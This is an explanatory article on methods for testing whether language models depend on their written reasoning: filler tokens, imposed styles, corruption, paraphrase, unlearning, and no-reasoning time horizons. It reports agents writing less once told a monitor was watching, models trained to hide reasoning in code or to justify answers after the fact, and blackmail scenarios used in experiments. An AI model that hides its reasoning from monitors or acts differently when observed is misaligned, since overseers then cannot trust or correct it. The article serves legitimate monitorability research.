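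Each position in the text can draw only on what comes before it, so a model processes the start of a problem without access to the rest. When the problem is repeated, the model can process the start again with the whole question available. This might be why repeats helped some models more than meaningless filler did, although the two helped Opus 4.5 about equally.

Filler can also lower accuracy. On a separate set of generated arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53.2% to 31.8% when the prompt included the numbers up to 100, but rose to 68.3% when each problem appeared ten times. Opus 4.5 scored 46.8% on the same set with no filler, 58.7% with the numbers up to 100, and 55.5% with the numbers up to 1,000.

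One reader of Greenblatt's results suggested that the prompt's wording might explain the gain. The original prompt told models that the filler would give them extra space to process the problem, which could have hinted that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt tested this by changing the wording for Opus 4.5:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, with the original explanation | 51.1% |
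| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as distractor tokens | 51.1% |
| The original explanation, but no filler | 45.8% |

Promising filler without including it made almost no difference. The kind of filler hardly mattered either. Opus 4.5 scored 50% with repeated dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum, a dummy Latin text.

It's less clear what the model computes at these positions. Greenblatt first described the result as very basic metacognition, because the model seems to decide what to work on at each token, but later acknowledged that something less interesting might explain it. Both sets of problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so filler may not help much with other kinds of problems.

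### Extra tokens and retained gain

A model that keeps some of its accuracy in an unsuitable style may owe part of it to the extra tokens. In Greenblatt's figures, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. If this is its free-reasoning baseline, filler alone retained (51.0 − 45.2) / (90.6 − 45.2), or about 13%, of the gain from reasoning. Extra tokens might fully explain a style's retained gain of 10% on these problems, but they would be a poor explanation for 70%.

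The share is much larger for GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes a test on 897 competition problems, apparently most of Greenblatt's set. Astra solved 77.1% of them immediately, and adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its accuracy by 12.4 points. The post gives no score for Astra with free reasoning, but reasoning could have added at most 22.9 points, so filler retained at least 12.4 / 22.9, or about 54%, of the gain from reasoning. The margin of error on the 12.4 points puts this minimum between 44% and 64%.

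If Astra kept half its gain on these problems while reasoning in emojis, meaningless tokens could account for all of the gain that remained. The same result in Opus 4.5 would suggest that the emojis contained useful information, or that the model was breaking the rule.

Researchers can allow for this by using accuracy with filler as the lower baseline:

**gain retained beyond filler = (styled − filler) / (free − filler)**

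In the earlier invented example, a model scores 40% with no reasoning, 75% when reasoning in rhyme and 90% when reasoning freely, so rhyme retains 70% of the gain from reasoning. If the model scores 46% with filler, and the gain is measured from that score instead, rhyme retains (75 − 46) / (90 − 46), or 66%. The correction is larger when the model scores poorly in the required style. If it scored 50% when reasoning in emojis, the retained gain would fall from 20% to 9%.

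The filler should contain about as many tokens as the styled reasoning, and researchers have to test it on the same model. The team that had Qwen2.5-7B reason in emojis suspected that the extra tokens caused the model's gain, but the weakest models in Greenblatt's experiment did not improve with filler, so that explanation needs a direct test. Subtracting the gain from filler may also overcorrect, because a model looking for a rhyme has to use some of its computation on the rhyme and may have less to spare at each token than a model reading a list of numbers.

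Counting also looks nothing like reasoning, so it can't show whether the appearance of reasoning helps. A *pseudo-reasoning* prompt tells the model to write what looks like worked steps without doing the calculation. For 47 × 86, the model might write, "First I separate the problem into parts. Next I work out each part. Finally I combine them." If this text helped more than filler of the same length, the number of tokens couldn't explain the difference.

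That cause could still be useful content. The sentence about separating the problem into parts contains no arithmetic, but it names a method, and choosing a method may be the hard part of some problems. A program can search pseudo-reasoning for intermediate results much more easily than for a plan. The ban on calculating is also a rule the model has to follow, and following it may itself hurt performance. Merely looking like reasoning may not help much, since reasoning about a different question helped Ballon and colleagues' models little.

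### Making problems that need written reasoning

A model can do well without written reasoning because it remembers the answers. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 could immediately answer 80% to 90% of the problems in several well-known sets of competition maths, including past AIME papers. It did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, which suggests that it remembered the answers, since a model working them out should fail more often on the hard problems. Greenblatt therefore collected problems from easier or more obscure competitions, and on these accuracy fell with difficulty. The well-known sets would have made written reasoning look unnecessary even for problems that the model might not have been able to solve if they were new.

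In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) built problems that let them control how many steps a model had to take. They were studying whether someone reading the model's reasoning could tell when an irrelevant detail had influenced its decision. In one case, a model had to choose a flight, and the prompt mentioned that one airline's parent company had broken wage laws. A model could take in a single fact like that without writing anything.

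To make written reasoning necessary, they split the fact into a chain. In a simplified example, Meridian Air Group operates Airline A under licence, Meridian contracts its ground handling to Kestrel Services, and Kestrel was fined for withholding overtime pay. The real chains were longer, and their links were scattered through the prompt, so the model had to find and connect them.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland then asked each model directly, with and without written reasoning, whether each option was linked to its fact. They varied the number of links to find a chain length at which accuracy was high with reasoning and collapsed without it. Six links were enough for most of the seven models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed 15. The facts were no harder to understand in a long chain than in a short one, so the number of steps probably caused the collapse.

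This kind of problem would work well for testing unsuitable styles. Researchers could lengthen the chain until the model failed without reasoning, then check that it still failed with filler. If the model succeeded with free reasoning, it would need more than extra positions at which to compute. Researchers could then have it reason in rhyme on chains of two links and of fifteen, with the same companies and the same kind of question. Reasoning only in numbers would be harder, since the model would have to invent a code for the companies' names.

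The direct question doesn't guarantee that the model will work through the chain when it makes a decision. When the model needed several links to work out the detail about an airline or other option, the reader noticed the detail's influence in 51% of the cases where it had changed the model's choice, compared with 12% when a single remark gave the model the detail. The reader may have missed some cases because it saw only a summary of the Claude models' reasoning, which could have left out some of the links. A phrase such as "withholding overtime pay" may also have put a model off an airline without the model tracing the full connection.

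The right length also depends on the model, and may soon be out of date. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes on a different lookup task with up to ten steps without writing any reasoning, so it might not need to write any for chains of six links either.

### What the latest models can do without writing

Researchers often describe this ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a human would need for problems that the model solves 50% of the time. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each competition problem would take a student who had qualified for AIME. For the models that could use repeats, repeating the problem several times increased the time horizon by a factor of about 1.3.

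Even a rough estimate is difficult for GPT-6 Astra because it rarely fails on many of the available tests. The September 2026 post reports results on 37 sets of tasks, in which Astra was told to give the final answer as the first token of its reply. The tests ran at low reasoning effort, and Astra used no reasoning tokens, according to the records. It scored at least 98% on ten of the sets.

Fitting a curve to the 31 sets with short answers gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours. When the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. When they instead left out the sets with almost no failures, it was about 9 minutes. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes, but they think it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Adding the imaginary tasks makes the estimate more plausible, but also makes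 it depend partly on an assumption about where Astra would fail.

The UK AI Security Institute measured the same ability using only maths problems. The September post cites an estimate from the institute of 30 minutes for Astra, while 凤凰网科技's account of the institute's December report gives 40 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how long Astra took to answer.

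A single time horizon also hides large differences between tasks. Astra's time horizon was about 24 minutes on the competition maths problems but about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle in which every entry restricts the others. Astra solved 15% of the KenKen puzzles and 31% of the sudokus. A person might spend the same time on a sudoku and a geometry problem, but the sudoku may involve more steps that have to be done in order.

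On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, Astra answered 89% of the questions correctly without reasoning. Reasoning could therefore add at most 11 points, too few to measure the retained gain reliably without a much larger set of questions. The open models that Ballon and colleagues tested scored at most 42% without reasoning and gained a lot from it, so an unsuitable-style test on these questions could have given a clear result for them.

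Two changes in how developers build models seem to be increasing this ability. One is more accurate text prediction (lower perplexity), which OpenAI linked to unwritten reasoning in November 2026. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same relationship and argues that all leading developers should publish their figures.

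The other is in the model's architecture, since OpenAI found that some changes to it also improve unwritten reasoning. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, as draganover notes. Such a model sends its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it produces a token. In the example with 60 layers, two passes would allow twelve steps in a row instead of six. Filler can't add steps in a row, so a looped model may have less need to write down intermediate results even on problems where dots wouldn't help.

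This ability matters for monitoring because a model can stop writing reasoning it doesn't need. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less once they were told a monitor was watching. Taylor and colleagues conclude from the UK institute's tests that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### Reasoning that is used but not needed

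A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may still use the reasoning when it has some. The clearest sign of this is a problem that the model gets right immediately but wrong after reasoning, because text that played no part in the answer couldn't have made it wrong. In Lanham and colleagues' 2023 experiment, reasoning lowered accuracy on HellaSwag by 5 points, so the model evidently followed its reasoning to wrong answers on some questions that it could have answered correctly without any.

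An average score can hide problems that a model solves when it answers immediately but gets wrong after reasoning. Suppose a model solves 77 of 100 problems immediately and 90 with reasoning. It might still solve all 77 and have gained 13, or it might have lost 5 and gained 18. Researchers need the results for each problem to distinguish these cases, and they need to run each problem several times because a model may change its answer by chance.

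Filler can cause a model to get questions wrong that it would otherwise get right. Astra scored 92.5% on a numerical test of strategic scheming without filler, and about 14 points lower when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 10. The added numbers can't have been a step in its reasoning. A drop in accuracy after written reasoning could likewise come from distraction, so it is better evidence that the reasoning produced the answer if the wrong answer follows from a mistake in the text.

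Researchers can look for cases where a model uses written reasoning it doesn't need by planting mistakes in its reasoning about problems it reliably solves without writing any. If the model follows a mistake to a wrong answer, it used the reasoning. But a model is especially likely to notice and correct mistakes on problems it can solve unaided, so the test can miss many cases where the model would have used correct reasoning.

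## Comparing the tests with each other and with known cases

Planting mistakes in a model's reasoning can fail to reveal that the model used it, and the other tests also sometimes give wrong results. These errors are hard to catch because researchers usually cannot independently check whether a model relied on what it wrote. One solution is to train a model to reason in a particular way, then see whether a test detects it.

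### Models with a known defect

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open reasoning model, to each have one of three defects. They used problems such as finding the largest connected group of 1s in a grid or counting the working days between two dates. Another small model solved less than 20% of these problems without written reasoning and more than 90% with it, so a model that reasons normally should need its written reasoning to solve them.

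One copy learned to justify an answer after the fact, by writing an ordinary solution that led to the right answer given in its prompt. Another learned to write its reasoning in a code that replaced numbers and key terms with other words. A third learned to write filler before answering, such as reasoning about dates when the question was about a string of 1s and 0s.

To detect these defects, Liu and colleagues compared the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning with the probability after they removed the reasoning, reworded it, or replaced it with equally long reasoning about another kind of problem. Let *L* be the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. It is 0 if the model is certain of the answer and grows as the probability falls. The three measures are then:

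**necessity = (L(none) − L(own)) / (L(none) + L(own))**

**paraphrasability = (L(own) − L(reworded)) / (L(own) + L(reworded))**

**substantivity = (L(other) − L(own)) / (L(other) + L(own))**

Here "own" is the model's own reasoning, "none" is no reasoning, and "other" is reasoning about another problem. All three measures lie between −1 and 1. If removing the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 90% to 20%, necessity is 0.88. But a drop from 99% to 90% gives 0.83, so a small change can produce a high score if the model was almost certain to begin with.

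Liu and colleagues expected each defect to produce a different pattern:

| Model | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reasoning | Positive | About 0 | Positive |
| Justifies after the fact | About 0 | No prediction | No prediction |
| Writes in code | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Writes empty filler | Positive | About 0 | About 0 |

Each measure detected the defect it was designed for. As training went on, necessity fell in the copy of the model that justified its answers, paraphrasability fell in the one that wrote in code, and substantivity fell in the one that wrote filler. The drop in paraphrasability was clearest early in training and later weakened on the grid problems. The code and filler copies were also hard to train without losing accuracy, which may explain why some scores didn't match the predictions.

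These were easy cases, though. When Liu and colleagues removed the reasoning from the copy that justified its answers, they left the right answer in the prompt, so the copy only had to repeat it. For the filler copy, they replaced its reasoning with the kind of irrelevant reasoning it had learned to write, so the replacement hardly changed anything. Like any test that removes the reasoning, the necessity measure also can't detect reasoning that a model uses but doesn't need.

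In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created known cases by changing what a model treats as true. Suppose one version of a model treats Berlin as the capital of France and another treats London as the capital. Both will answer No if asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. A good test should give the first version a higher score for an explanation that mentions Berlin than for one that mentions London. Guessing would rank the two explanations correctly half the time.

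Replacing the explanation with filler was the best test overall, although the best test varied by task and model. Tests that measured changes in the answer's probability generally did better than those that recorded only whether the answer changed. But the researchers wrote many of the explanations to match the altered beliefs, so a test can succeed by detecting that an explanation fits what the model believes, even if the model didn't use that explanation to reach its answer.

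### Why the tests disagree

A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B but its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning is counted as unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran this test on three small open models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought that led to a hinted answer failed.

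They then gave the failed chains two other tests. In the filler test, they replaced the whole chain with three dots, and the chain passed if the answer changed. The *unlearning* test, which Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changes the model instead of the text. Researchers train a copy of the model to make the content of one reasoning step less likely, then ask the copy to answer without reasoning. If its answer changes, the model seems to have been using the knowledge in that step. The chain passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer.

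Many of the chains that failed the hint test passed one of these. The results for the professor hint were:

| Model | Questions | Passed filler test | Passed unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | School science (ARC-Easy) | 61 of 158 (39%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Science and common sense (OpenBookQA) | 16 of 54 (30%) | 32 of 34 (94%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 12 of 68 (18%) | 47 of 56 (84%) |
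| Gemma-3-4B | School science (ARC-Easy) | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 239 of 711 (34%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | Science and common sense (OpenBookQA) | 34 of 233 (15%) | 25 of 191 (13%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 0 of 83 (0%) | 0 of 83 (0%) |

These two sets of passes come from mostly different chains, so they don't confirm each other. A chain passes the filler test only if removing its content changes the answer, whereas it is eligible for the unlearning test only if the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On the yes-or-no questions, for example, 56 of Llama's 68 chains failed the filler test, and 56 were eligible for unlearning.

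The three tests give different results because they measure different things. The hint test checks whether the text reveals a known influence on the answer, the filler test checks whether the answer depends on the text's content, and the unlearning test checks whether the model uses the knowledge in the text when it answers without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning can produce an answer without revealing everything that shaped it, as happened with the diagnoses of thyroid patients, so the same reasoning can fail the hint test and pass the filler test.

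Zaman and Srivastava also took reasoning that a model wrote after seeing the professor hint and placed it after the same question with the hint removed. This raised the probability of the hinted answer even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor, so at least part of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning.

They suggest that much of the missing disclosure is incompleteness, as in a summary that leaves things out. They show that if Gemma answers a question 16 times, the chance that at least one chain mentions the professor is almost 90%. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains would reach that figure over 16 attempts, and a reader who sees one chain would still usually learn nothing about the hint. For two less obvious kinds of hint, more attempts made little difference.

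A problem with the unlearning test is that training a model to forget one thing can disturb others. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) measured this by having Llama-3-8B unlearn irrelevant sentences. On average, 36.3% of chains passed when the model unlearned the real steps, and 22.1% still passed when it unlearned sentences unrelated to the question. Only the difference of 14.2 points is evidence that the content of the steps mattered. The strength of the training also matters. When Zaman and Srivastava tuned the test for Gemma on school science, doubling the learning rate raised the pass rate from 27% to 80%, but it also changed more than a tenth of the model's answers to other questions.

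If all the tests measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with three small models in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They used four tests, which cut the reasoning short, reworded it, planted a mistake in it or replaced it with filler. They trained each model on one test and measured its scores on the other three. Scores improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on another. About 36 would have improved if the tests were unrelated and scores were as likely to rise as fall. Training on the unlearning test improved scores on other tests more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons.

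Some disagreement between the tests comes from how they are scored. A paraphrase test counts an unchanged answer as a success, while a corruption test counts it as a failure. A model whose answers don't depend on its written reasoning will therefore get a perfect score on the paraphrase test and zero on the corruption test.

When two tests disagree, it can also be unclear which is wrong. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a comparison of two models that an outside standard had already ranked by how much they disclose in their reasoning. One measure of how much each model needs its written reasoning ranked them in the opposite order. The measure may be faulty, but both rankings could also be right, because a model can disclose a great deal in reasoning that it doesn't need.

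### When a test changes how the model gets its answer

More generally, a test may alter the process it is meant to measure. Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University studied how GPT-OSS-20B adds three-digit numbers in *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026). For 111 + 435, the model wrote 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546. They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model continued with 641, which follows from the altered number, or with the original 541.

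The model followed the altered number in only 21.1% of 256 problems. The researchers suspected that it was detecting the conflict and taking its information from elsewhere, whereas the usual reading of a corruption test would be that the step contributed little to the answer. A transformer takes information from earlier text through *attention*, which determines how much each position draws on each earlier one. The researchers recorded the attention patterns from unaltered problems and forced the model to use them on the altered ones. The model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time.

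Forcing any attention pattern on the model could have caused the increase, so Kang and colleagues also tried patterns recorded from altered problems. With these, the model followed the altered number only 14.7% of the time. The increase therefore came from using the pattern of a normal run, which suggests that the model normally relies on this step much more than the first result implied.

A simpler experiment supports this. The number 511 appears twice, once as the result of the first sum and once at the start of the next. Changing only the first copy affected the next result 9.4% of the time, and changing only the second affected it 21.1% of the time. Changing both made the model follow the altered number every time. The model apparently relied on the written number as long as the two copies agreed.

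The general objection is that an intervention may switch the model to another mechanism. If a researcher changes a step that normally produces the answer, the model may reach the same answer through a backup, which would wrongly suggest that it normally ignores the step. Kang and colleagues point out that the opposite error is also possible, because an intervention can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

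Three-digit addition makes backups likely, because the model may be able to find the sum without writing anything. A model should have fewer backups on problems it can't solve without writing. Kang and colleagues suspect that backups will persist even on those problems, because each step is still easy by itself and a model can redo it.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in *Thought Branches*. They used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing, and inserted sentences that might discourage these actions, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other chains of thought changed the final decision very little on average. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated at the same point had much larger effects, sometimes preventing the action entirely. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5%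 of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4% of the model's own. The model's sentences may have suited the situation better, but the difference suggests that inserting text from another source can make reasoning look less important than it is.

### Why the objection is strongest for imposed styles

A planted mistake changes one number in a chain of thought that the model otherwise wrote in its usual way. An imposed style changes the whole chain, so the model may use a different mechanism from the first word. If verse is too awkward for working through arithmetic, a model that normally relies on its written steps could do the arithmetic internally and then write a couplet around the result. Its accuracy would not drop, but this wouldn't show that its usual written reasoning plays no part in producing its answers.

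The opposite can also happen. A model may normally solve a problem internally and add an explanation. If it has to reason in a language it knows poorly, it may rely more on what it writes, and a mistake there may lead to a wrong answer. The styled reasoning would then produce the answer even though the ordinary reasoning didn't.

Macar and colleagues' solution of using text the model might have written anyway isn't available for most unsuitable styles. A researcher could generate thousands of ordinary chains of thought without finding one in rhyme. Researchers can choose among milder variations, such as short and long chains or chains with and without equations, but these obstruct reasoning much less.

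Researchers can best guard against the model solving problems internally by choosing ones it fails both without reasoning and with filler. If it solves such a problem while reasoning in rhyme, it is unlikely to have done all the work internally. Researchers can then plant a mistake in the verse to see whether the model uses the mistake in reaching its answer. This only tests how the model works when it rhymes, so they would need to plant a similar mistake in its ordinary reasoning to find out whether it works the same way there.

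Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zaman and Srivastava included an imposed style among the tests they checked against known cases. The models with trained defects would be a good place to start testing one. A copy that sees the answer in its prompt should stay accurate in any style it can write without much effort. If it does worse in rhyme, the loss must come from the difficulty of writing in rhyme, because the model never needed the reasoning to get the answer.

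### The six tests side by side

| Test | What researchers change | What stays fixed | What a changed answer supports | What an unchanged answer supports | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed style | The form of the whole chain, as the model writes it | The question and the model | The style obstructs steps that the model uses | The styled text still holds the useful steps, or the model doesn't need them | The effort of keeping to the style, or a switch to another mechanism |
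| Early answering | Everything after the cut | The text before the cut | Something in the later text affects the answer | The model could already give this answer at the cut | The model may copy an answer already in the text, or respond badly to a forced ending |
| Paraphrase | The wording | The meaning, as far as possible | The model uses a code or some other feature of the wording | The answer doesn't depend on the exact wording | Rewording can remove doubts and checks, and a model that ignores the text also passes |
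| Corruption | One step or number | The text before it | The model uses that step, especially if the new answer follows from the mistake | The model can reach the answer without that step being correct | The model may repair the mistake silently |
| Filler | All the content | The approximate number of tokens | The content of the reasoning helps | The model needs extra tokens at most | The filler may distract the model |
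| Removal | The content and the extra tokens | The question | The model needs to write something | The model can answer without writing, though it may use its reasoning when it has some | The model may remember the answer or reason where researchers can't see it |

### One problem, six tests

Suppose a theatre has 38 rows of 27 seats. It keeps 151 seats for its own guests and divides the rest equally among 7 schools. A model normally writes that 38 × 27 = 1,026, that 1,026 − 151 = 875, and that 875 / 7 = 125. With free reasoning, it gives the right answer in 96 of 100 runs. These are its invented results on the six tests:

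| Test | Right answers in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Imposed style (reasoning in rhyme) | 90 |
| Paraphrase | 95 |
| Corruption (875 becomes 805) | 78 |
| Early answering (after the first calculation) | 55 |
| Filler of the same length | 34 |
| Removal | 30 |

On their own, the top three tests would suggest that the written reasoning hardly matters, because the model usually still answers 125 when it rhymes or is given a reworded version or a false number. The bottom three would suggest that the reasoning matters a great deal. With the tests evenly split, the results make sense only if one explanation fits all six.

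The removal test shows that the model usually needs to write something. The filler test shows that the extra tokens provide only 4 of the 66 points the model gains from reasoning, so most of the gain must come from the content. After the first calculation, the model can finish the other two internally about half the time, so both the product and the later steps seem to help. The paraphrase result means little by itself, but combined with these results it shows that the model uses the meaning of those steps and not their exact wording.

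The corruption result still seems inconsistent with the model needing the content, because the model should then often divide 805 by 7 and answer 115. But the line with the false number also contains 1,026 and 151, so the model can redo the subtraction. To prevent this, the researchers change the product to 1,096 wherever it appears and change 875 to 945, so that the later numbers agree with the false product. The model now answers 135, the result of 945 / 7, in 80 of 100 runs. It was also using the written numbers in the original test, which missed this because the model could recover the correct number.

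The rhyme result may have occurred because the verse contains the same numbers, or because the instruction to rhyme led the model to solve the problem another way. To find out which, the researchers make the same consistent change to the numbers in the verse. If the model answers 135 again, the verse was producing the answer. If it still answers 125, the verse probably didn't produce the answer, even though the ordinary reasoning did.

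None of this would show that the reasoning is faithful, because the model might have found 1,026 by a method it didn't write down.
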